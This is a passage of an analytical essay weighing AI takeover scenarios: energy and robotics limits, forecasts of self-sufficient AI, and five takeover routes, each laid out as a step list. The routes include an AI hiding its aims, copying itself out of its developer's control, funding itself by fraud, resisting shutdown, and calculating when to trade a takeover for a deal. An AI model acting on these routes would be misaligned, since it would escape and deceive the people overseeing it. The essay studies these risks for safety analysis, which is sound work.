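| 2.7 × 10¹⁰ (less biological detail) | 1 | 9.7 × 10¹¹ W | 80 per cent of US capacity |
| 30 | 8 billion | 8.6 × 10¹² W | 7 times US capacity |
| 30 | 1 million | 1.1 × 10⁹ W | The largest AI data centre of 2026 |

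The factor of 30 is optimistic because it leaves out the energy for moving data between chips and memory, which Cannell thinks could multiply the total a hundredfold or more. A hundredfold increase would raise the last row to about 110 gigawatts. Energy could therefore limit the number of human-level AI systems for years, but it doesn't rule out a system smarter than any person. It also isn't clear that an AI would have to outthink all 8 billion people together, since most of them would have no part in stopping it.

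### Cannell's argument against a sudden takeoff

Cannell uses the brain's efficiency to argue against one scenario, which he attributes to Yudkowsky. In it, an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code and becomes many thousands of times more capable within hours or days, on the hardware it already has. It then designs nanotechnology and defeats everyone.

Yudkowsky claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than physics allows. If so, computers that had just caught up with the brain could still improve a millionfold, and an AI might make those improvements very quickly. Cannell calculates that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for conventional computers. In his analysis, a bit reliable enough for computing takes about 1 electronvolt, 50 times Landauer's minimum. From this he estimates the minimum power the brain needs: up to 1 watt to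 send signals along its wiring, and another 0.1 to 1 watt for the calculations at its roughly 10¹⁴ connections. The brain actually uses 10 or 20 watts.

He estimates that GPUs are within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own practical limit. By the time an AI matches the brain, its designers will have used up most of the possible gains in efficiency. Becoming much smarter would then require many more chips and much more electricity, which take time to get.

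*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, disputes the physics. An engineer can in principle recover most of the energy that represents a bit, losing only the 0.02 electronvolts no matter how reliable the bit is. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. The obstacle to approaching Landauer's limit is therefore the difficulty of building such computers, which a superintelligence might be good at overcoming.

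Cannell conceded that he should always have specified conventional computers. He doubts that reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, will be practical soon. Hardly anyone has tried to build them. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who works on reversible computing, estimated total spending on the field at tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing.

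Other critics replied that an AI could use more GPUs. Cannell answered in 2023 that Nvidia did not yet make a million high-end GPUs a year and could not expand tenfold quickly. Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would grow from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 to about 1.3 million in November 2026. Cannell may have underestimated how soon the hardware would exist, but building it still took years and hundreds of billions of dollars.

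His argument is weaker on software, as he admits. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, through better software as well as better chips. Progress that fast suggests that current systems still waste a lot of energy.

The argument also does little to rule out a takeover by a large number of AIs. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the human brain's power use at about 20 watts, so the 946 megawatts of Colossus 2 would power about 47 million brains. If AI ever matched the brain's efficiency, that one site could run more AIs than Canada has people. If each AI used 30 times as much power as a brain, it could run about 1.6 million.

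The supply of turbines, electrical transformers and memory chips limits AI now, as does construction time. Landauer's limit is so remote that it would constrain only an AI that had already overcome all of these shortages and delays, presumably long after any takeover.

### An AI population without people

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk at METR, proposed a milestone called self-sufficient AI in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. AI would reach it when AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support them, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

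Being able to do the work is not enough to meet the definition. An AI might know how to maintain a power station, but if people were still doing the maintenance when they died, it might not build the necessary robots before the electricity failed. Copying would be easy at first, because the AI could compress itself to fit more copies on the same chips. Eventually it would have to mine quartz, build chip factories and find new sources of energy. It would also have to cope with pollution from its own industry and dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

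Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and that it more likely than not will exist within ten. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their work as soon as they can, and obstacles such as regulation to add at most a couple of years. The waiting times for turbines and transformers make that estimate of the delay look optimistic, unless the AI needs little new equipment or can produce it much faster.

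### The debate between Cotra and Lee

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks self-sufficient AI is much further away. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 discussion with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, he puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years at under 10 per cent. His median forecast is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are limited by their AI rather than their bodies, in which case better AI would make thousands of existing robots useful at once. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands (see the section on embodiment). He also cites Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels. They needed no major breakthrough and seemed ready to spread everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier,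 but they still haven't.

A robot may also need a new part after days, whereas a human body heals small injuries and can work for decades. If an elbow motor cost $500 and lasted a week, replacing it would cost $26,000 a year, before labour, for that joint alone. Lee concedes that cheap, durable robots with clumsy hands might be good enough if someone redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

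The number of robots needed matters as much as their quality. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. Manufacturers made 13,000 humanoids in 2025. If production doubled every year, they would make about 13 million in 2035, bringing the total made since the start of 2025 to nearly 27 million, which would be plenty by Cotra's estimate but far too few by Lee's.

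Chip factories also depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and rarely write down. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working. Lee thinks that if they all disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the workers' textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because chips are scarce and automating their production is profitable. A sufficiently intelligent AI could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. But both kinds of learning require working factories, and an AI that had to learn after a disaster would be using up its existing chips while it learned.

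Lee's best argument is that companies have little reason to automate a job completely while people are cheaper for the last few per cent. They get most of the savings by automating 95 to 99 per cent of the job with specialised machines and hiring a person for the rest. But an AI cannot be self-sufficient until machines can do all of the work, including repairs in a crawl space and odd jobs at a mine in Chile.

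For the same reason, the two disagree about how many people an AI-run economy would still need. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions. She asks whether a later AI could manage with a thousand unskilled people who wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks AI might direct workers this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he rejects the figure of a thousand because the necessary jobs are scattered around the world. He suggests tens of millions but admits he doesn't know.

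Nobody has measured how many workers the supply chain needs, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain and track that number. The number matters for takeover because an AI could perhaps coerce or recruit a few thousand people in secret, but could hardly do so with ten million.

She also mentions a route that avoids humanoid robots, in which a superintelligence might direct laboratory research leading to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably find some solution, though it might take decades. Their forecasts differ partly because she gives this route much more weight.

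### The industrial explosion

Robots that can make more robots could multiply very fast. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought describes as a rough note, tries to estimate how fast and divides the process into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Forethought expects a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. Better instructions would roughly double each worker's productivity, better management would triple each firm's, and people who had lost office jobs would double the manual workforce. These gains probably overlap, since the best firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers.

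In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Two rough estimates suggest that the number of robots would double in about a year at first. The first is based on American manufacturing, whose physical capital is worth about two years of its output. If the sector made only more of itself, it would double in two years, and Forethought expects smarter management to cut this to one year or less. The second assumes that a $100,000 humanoid robot does the work of six people who each earn $40,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. Having to build new factories lengthens this to one or two years, and the savings from free AI labour shorten it again.

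In the third stage, nanotechnology takes over, and the doubling time falls to days or weeks. This estimate is based on fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. They show that complicated things can copy themselves that quickly.

An experience curve connects the stages. As an industry produces more, its costs fall, and Forethought estimates that robots will double in number one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, for example, and the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. The table shows how long it would take to reach a doubling time of under a week.

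| First doubling | Doublings before growth speeds up twofold | Time until doublings take less than a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 2 years |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 years |
| 1 year | 5 | 10 years |
| 2 years | 3 | 12 years |
| 2 years | 5 | 20 years |

The starting value is doubtful. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. The first estimate also counts only manufacturers' capital, but a self-copying industry also needs mines, power stations and transport. A whole economy's capital is usually worth about three years of its output, so the first doubling would take about three years if nobody consumed anything and AI brought no other improvement. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years, but their makers drew materials and workers from a much larger economy.

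Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) raises the same objection to former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's vision of robot factories covering the Nevada desert. Robots would have to mine and transport the factories' materials, and someone would have to build those robots first. Output of every component has to grow along with output of the finished product, so the slowest-growing component limits the overall rate. Forethought acknowledges this as a major uncertainty. Gas turbines illustrate the risk. As orders surged, the average wait for one rose from about two years in 2021 to almost five in 2025. Manufacturers report a shortage of people skilled in precision casting and coatings, though capable robots would relieve that particular shortage.

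Even the faster cases in the table take years, counted from the point when robots can do all physical work. To take over within months, an AI would have to act before the industrial explosion, while it still depended on people, or wait until people had largely built a robot economy for it.

### A reason to keep people alive

An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would soon lose its electricity and, over the following years, its chips. If any of its goals require it to survive, it has a strong reason not to do this.

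An AI's dependence on human workers protects people only partly. An AI whose goal did not require it to survive would not have this reason to spare them, and one that overestimated its robots might kill people it still needed. Needing tens of millions of workers is also no reason to spare the other 99 per cent of humanity, although the workers need food, medicine and families, and would be unlikely to keep working through a massacre.

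Dependence also does not prevent control. Cotra herself thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in power while people still did essential physical work for them. Human rulers have always depended on the labour of those they ruled. Workers could in theory defeat an AI by refusing to run the grid, but the same grid supplies their hospitals and water pumps. They would have to agree to a shutdown that harmed their own families before it harmed the AI, while the AI read their messages and offered good pay to anyone who stayed at work.

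## Which routes to takeover need which premises

How much an AI's need for money, chips and labour protects people depends on how the takeover happens. An AI that strikes alone has to overcome every shortage quickly, but one that companies and governments have already put in charge of power stations and armies may face few shortages.

### A sudden strike

In the route that Bostrom and Yudkowsky made famous, a single system does everything.

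1. An AI slightly better than people at AI research improves its own design again and again, mostly on hardware it already has.
2. It hides its aims until it is ready.
3. It designs a weapon that nobody can defend against, and gets a few unwitting people to make the first parts.
4. It attacks everywhere at once, then runs the world with machines of its own.

The fast takeover scenario hardly depends on statelessness, because an AI that is nearly certain to win need not care what it would lose by failing. It needs only a weak form of immortality, since the AI has to go a few weeks without being switched off. But it needs the strong form of scalability, in which the AI's power grows enormously on roughly the same hardware, and the strong form of freedom from cost, in which its weapon is quick and cheap to make.

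Some proponents describe a takeover without nanotechnology, in which the AI steals money, breaks into most of the world's computers, and bribes or threatens people into spreading new diseases. This attack relies on ordinary laboratories, so it needs weaker premises. But the AI must then restore industry without the people who ran it, which requires the strong premises.

### An escaped AI that grows in hiding

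METR's work on rogue replication covers most of this route, and Karnofsky's "AI headquarters" supplies the end of it.

1. An AI's weights leak, or it copies itself out of its developer's control.
2. It earns money, probably through fraud, and rents or steals computing power.
3. It hides its machines and replaces lost copies faster than people can remove them.
4. Once it has a safe base, it gathers weapons and allies and challenges governments.

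Weak forms of all four premises are enough for the first three steps. Losing a copy must do the AI little harm, some copies must survive, and the population must grow and earn enough to cover its expenses. The last step is harder because income from fraud would build up slowly. To win within months, a hidden AI would need the strong forms of scalability and freedom from cost.

### Many deployed systems turning at once

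An AI doesn't need to hide or grow by itself if people install it everywhere. *Takeover Not Required*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that they will. The route described below combines this argument with Cotra's forecast of fully automated armies.

1. Companies connect the best available AI to anything that makes money or saves lives.
2. Those that let it act without review outcompete those that check its decisions.
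3. The first AI able to threaten everyone is therefore probably running much of the economy already.
4. Armies automate too, and the systems use what they control.

The essay illustrates the second step with two investment firms that use equally good trading AIs. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it. The other follows the AI blindly, makes far more trades and earns much more.

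Competition may work more slowly elsewhere. If careful and careless firms start with equal shares of a market and grow by 10 and 20 per cent a year respectively, the careful firms still have about 30 per cent of the market after ten years. In medicine or power supply, regulators and insurers may also punish carelessness before it becomes profitable.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures automation by what would happen to a sector if its people left. On today's farms, the tractors would stand still and output would fall to zero. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce something, however little. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner adds nothing to a strong chess computer.

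Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. Supremacy in producing AI, which includes making chips and generating power, would follow as robots spread. Because this requires such a wide range of practical skills, she thinks AI would then beat people at almost any contest with a measurable physical result, from mining ore to blowing something up. By then every country would depend on an automated army, and a takeover would be "trivial" if the AI systems wanted one.

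Calling this "trivial" overlooks the problem of coordination. Rival armies would presumably use different models with opposing orders, and a revolt in one might hand victory to the other. In 2019, Christiano suggested that a central plan might not be necessary, because in a crisis such as a war, the failure of some automated systems could set off failures in others. Models that share training data or a developer could also share a fault.

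### A coup by people using AI

Coups have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, and enough refusals can stop one. Forethought argued in a 2025 report that AI could remove this safeguard.

1. A few leaders of a company, government or army gain control of AI systems that can do the work of many people.
2. The systems take over planning, surveillance, hacking and eventually fighting.
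3. The leaders seize power without the people who might have refused to help.

Forethought describes three ways to reach the first step. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI that obeys them personally. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model before a government buys it. Or a small group could keep the most powerful AI to itself while everyone else uses weaker models.

A successful coup of this kind leaves people in charge, so it isn't strictly an AI takeover, but it could easily become one. The plotters have to trust the AI with armed force, and they can't ask many people to check it without revealing the plot.

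In a coup by people using AI, the AI doesn't need to survive on its own or earn money, because the plotters control whether it stays on and their institution pays to run it. They do need enough copies to replace the human accomplices they lack, which is a weak form of scalability. If the army still consisted mostly of people, the plotters would also need robots, so they would do better to wait until the army had automated itself.

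### A gradual handover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control in which no AI has to plot anything.

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as votes and purchases, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work.
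3. As AI replaces the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems reward harmful results, AI pursues the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losses spread, because money buys political influence and political power shapes markets and culture.
6. People end up unable to direct important resources or decisions, and perhaps unable to secure what they need to live.

Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence on human work may matter more than the votes. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so the economy is largely people producing things for one another. Governments funded by oil show what can happen when a state needs its citizens less. They collect little tax and can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Automated police and soldiers would weaken citizens further, because human ones can refuse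 to fire on a crowd.

People might not notice the danger from their incomes, because in a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while automation spreads and collapse before it is complete. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI outbids them for land, energy and materials.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many systems, with no single defining event, so there is no attack to defeat. *The Economics of p(doom)* also counts a voluntary handover as an AI takeover. It argues that people would hand over control because slow human decisions would hold back growth and competitors would stop waiting for them. It expects full automation to raise growth towards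 20 to 30 per cent a year. Even at that extraordinary rate, output would take three or four years to double, which is slow for a takeover.

This route does not require immortality, because a company that retires one model can give its job to a better model instead of a person. It does not require statelessness either. It does require copies to be easier to produce than trained workers and cheaper to employ, but these are modest requirements. Kulveit and colleagues themselves write that AI can be replicated "at the cost of computing resources".

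But handing over decisions isn't enough to establish a takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki divide permanent disempowerment into three steps: a transfer of authority, an erosion of human influence, and the loss of every realistic way to restore that influence. They argue that each step needs its own evidence. For example, a government that lets AI write its budgets can still vote to stop. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons why such a vote might become harder to win, but the claim that it would become impossible is much more speculative.

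### The routes side by side

| Route | Statelessness | Immortality | Scalability | Freedom from cost | Who supplies the machines and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden strike | Not needed | Weak | Strong | Strong | The developer at first, then the AI |
| Growth in hiding | Weak | Weak | Weak, or strong if fast | Weak, or strong if fast | Victims, customers or a sponsor |
| Deployed systems turning together | Weak, or strong if they cannot communicate | Weak | Weak | Weak | Companies and governments, until the revolt |
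| Coup using AI | Not needed | Not needed | Weak | Not needed | The plotters' company or state |
| Gradual handover | Not needed | Not needed | Weak | Weak | Companies, governments and consumers |

Several entries are open to dispute. A defender of the sudden strike could say that it doesn't need scalability, because one brilliant system needs no copies. But the strong form of scalability covers a system's power as well as the number of copies, and Cannell disputes that ability could grow a thousandfold on fixed hardware.

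Growth in hiding doesn't require the strong form of immortality, in which escaped copies are impossible to eliminate. The AI can lose most of its copies as long as enough survive to carry on the plan.

Deployed systems that can exchange messages could agree on a time to act, so this route to takeover requires only weak statelessness. Without messages, they could act together only if the copies were so alike that each reached the same decision at the same moment, which is close to strong statelessness.

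A coup could require some immortality if loyal officials tried to cut power to the plotters' data centres. Plotters who already command the guards can prevent this with little help from the AI. They may also accept an AI that costs more than soldiers, because they want its obedience.

The gradual handover doesn't require machines to do everything. If Lee is right that people will stay cheaper than machines for the last few per cent of many jobs, workers keep some bargaining power and absolute disempowerment becomes less likely. Relative disempowerment could still happen, since a maintenance worker who takes instructions from an AI has little say in what the company does.

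If every strong premise is false, the sudden strike fails as its proponents describe it, and growth in hiding takes years. The gradual handover is almost unaffected, because people supply the machines, the money and the permission. The two remaining routes take years of preparation through ordinary purchases and promotions, but their final act could take days, so weak premises do not necessarily mean a slow takeover.

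The routes also need different protections. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking an essential step lowers the risk of that path but may leave others open. Strong security around a model's weights hinders an escape, but it doesn't stop a takeover by a chief executive who is entitled to use them. Limits on how much of an army may be automated would hinder both a coup and a revolt by deployed systems.

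### The gap between ability and control

James Fodor, who criticizes posts by Cotra, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky, objects that accounts of AI takeover skip the obstacles an AI must overcome to turn intelligence into control. He focuses on obstacles involving research, weapons and people.

Takeover accounts tend to assume that more and better researchers bring proportionally faster progress. Fodor notes that the number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about 70 years, with no obvious acceleration in science or the economy. He suspects that progress often depends on better data or on other ideas being worked out first. A scientist can't find out how a disease works by competing against a copy, which is how AI learned the board game Go.

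New weapons also need factories, materials and tests. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten to build and fit out.

Finally, Fodor doubts that an AI could command large numbers of people through text and video, since Napoleon and Hitler relied on personal presence and a record of success. An AI that used a human figurehead would depend on that person, and one that relied on bribes could not pay them if a government froze its accounts.

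Some of Fodor's evidence is weaker than it looks. Counting papers is a poor way to measure research, and much of the F-35's delay came from politics, changing requirements and the need to keep a pilot alive. The persuasion experiments of 2026 also weaken his doubts about influencing people through text, at least for small requests. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb in about three years, but it employed over 100,000 people and had the full support of the American government, which a secret AI project would lack. Fodor's main point still holds, because none of these objections shows that work taking years could be done in weeks.

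Fodor's obstacles apply mostly to the sudden strike and to growth in hiding. He expects people to obstruct the AI, but in Cotra's scenario they have already removed most of the obstacles by spending years building automated laboratories and armies before the AI turns on them.

### Whether delay favours a bargain

If a takeover needs robots, chips and supply lines that the AI doesn't yet have, the delay may also make the AI more open to a deal. People have little to offer an AI that is nearly certain to win quickly, but a deal might be more attractive than a long and risky campaign. For instance, the AI might reveal its aims and help with safety research in return for some resources of its own.

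A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a deal at 20 and getting caught at 0. People have a 10 per cent chance of discovering its plan in each month of preparation, and the plan succeeds if they don't. With a plan that takes *m* months, an attempt is worth

100 × 0.9^*m*

A one-week plan is worth about 97 and a one-year plan is worth 28. Both are worth more than the deal, so the AI would refuse it. If the plan takes 16 months or longer, the deal is worth more.

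Delay also makes imperfect defences more useful. A safeguard that stops 93 per cent of attempts offers poor protection against hackers who can keep trying, since they would have a 77 per cent chance of getting through in 20 independent attempts. An AI that expects its developer to retrain it after one failure has to succeed at the first attempt, and its chance of doing so is 7 per cent. This argument is strongest if the AI can find enough computing power only on its developer's servers, where people can watch it.

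Opponents reply that the AI needs less industry than this suggests. They imagine that everyone has died except one AI as clever as a brilliant human, which has a single chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. It collects more chips and panels from empty houses, builds more robots from spare parts, and has decades to work out how to make chips by simpler methods. The example weakens the assumption that killing everyone early would be suicidal for the AI, and an AI that believed it could survive this way would ask for a better deal. But even if the plan would work, it begins after the AI has won, so it doesn't make victory any faster.

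Trust is also a problem, because an AI that admits to hostile aims gives its developer a strong reason to retrain it, and a promise not to retrain it is hard to enforce. The AI may also expect a newer model with different aims to replace it within a year. It might then accept a modest offer, or make a takeover attempt it would otherwise have thought too risky.

### Checkpoints and the definition of superintelligence

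Delay would also give people chances to intervene. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this "checkpoints for intervention" argument from interviews and opinion pieces. The argument allows for the possibility of a superintelligence with goals that conflict with human values.

1. Before such a system could destroy humanity, several things would have to happen. People would have to build it, lose control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off.
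2. Each of these is a checkpoint at which people can intervene.
3. People can therefore prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions along the way.

The psychologist Steven Pinker advised anyone worried about a doomsday computer not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that an AI would want to preserve people because it would need them, much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice a hostile AI and turn it off. By 2023 he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, though mainly through misuse.

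Swoboda and colleagues are not convinced by the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence arrives, because they think it could do more than the argument assumes. They use Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Such a system could make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion and hack into weapons facilities. It would foresee attempts to shut it down and prepare by storing backups or making itself essential to the power grid.

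This reply assumes part of what is in dispute. Planning, persuasion and hacking are cognitive skills, so critics who grant that a superintelligence could exist must grant that it would have them. But the definition of superintelligence doesn't establish how quickly those skills would produce chips or electricity. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the AI would probably find resources "without human assistance", but their examples of markets, social media and hacked networks all depend on human labour. These examples support the narrower conclusion that the AI could obtain human help without permission. Foreseeing a shutdown also doesn't guarantee that the AI would survive it.

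The reply is therefore a much stronger objection to Schmidt's confidence in the off switch than to the checkpoint of a fully automated economy, which would still take years to build.

Swoboda and colleagues think the decision whether to build a superintelligence is the more promising checkpoint, but they doubt that people would use it well. Models can gain new abilities unexpectedly, and tools for explaining their inner workings can give misleading results. Experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous while companies compete to release it. An open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause, but no leading laboratory paused. OpenAI did delay some training after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that a company may stop, at least for a while, after an incident in its own systems.

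### Whether people would step in

MIRI argues in its essay that an AI can become hard to switch off regardless of how clever it is. Shutting down something that everyone uses requires agreement, and the harm from doing so grows with every year of use. If a hospital adopts AI and goes from saving 100 patients a week to saving 200, turning the AI off would mean 100 more deaths a week, even though saving 100 had once seemed acceptable.

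According to the essay, the American government considered switching off the country's electricity for two minutes to honour Thomas Edison after he died in 1931. Critics objected to the expense and the danger, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary minute of dimmed lights. Later blackouts show that the danger was real. One in the north-eastern United States in 2003 may have killed as many as 90 people, and about 700 people died when the Texas grid failed in 2021.

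But a tribute to an inventor is weak evidence of how people would respond to a threat. In the spring of 2020, governments that agreed on little else closed schools and businesses within weeks to slow COVID-19, but they did so after it had begun to kill people in large numbers. A revolt by deployed AI might give a similar warning, though probably too late, and a gradual handover might never give one.

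Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance, and that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but ignore feedback that would slow it. People respond to what they believe is happening. A rumour that a bank is failing can bring it down by making customers withdraw their money, and the expectation of powerful AI could likewise provoke major conflict before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

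The charge isn't entirely fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss attempts to resist. They worry that a remedy in one area can do damage in another. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, citizens rely on a government that no longer needs them. But Kulveit and colleagues say much less about strikes, boycotts and political movements, which have changed the course of earlier technologies. Conflict wouldn't necessarily favour human control, since a country at war has strong reasons to automate its army.

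Resistance is easier to organise when people can see what they are losing. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions it makes, so that voters could object to the trend while companies and armies still needed them.
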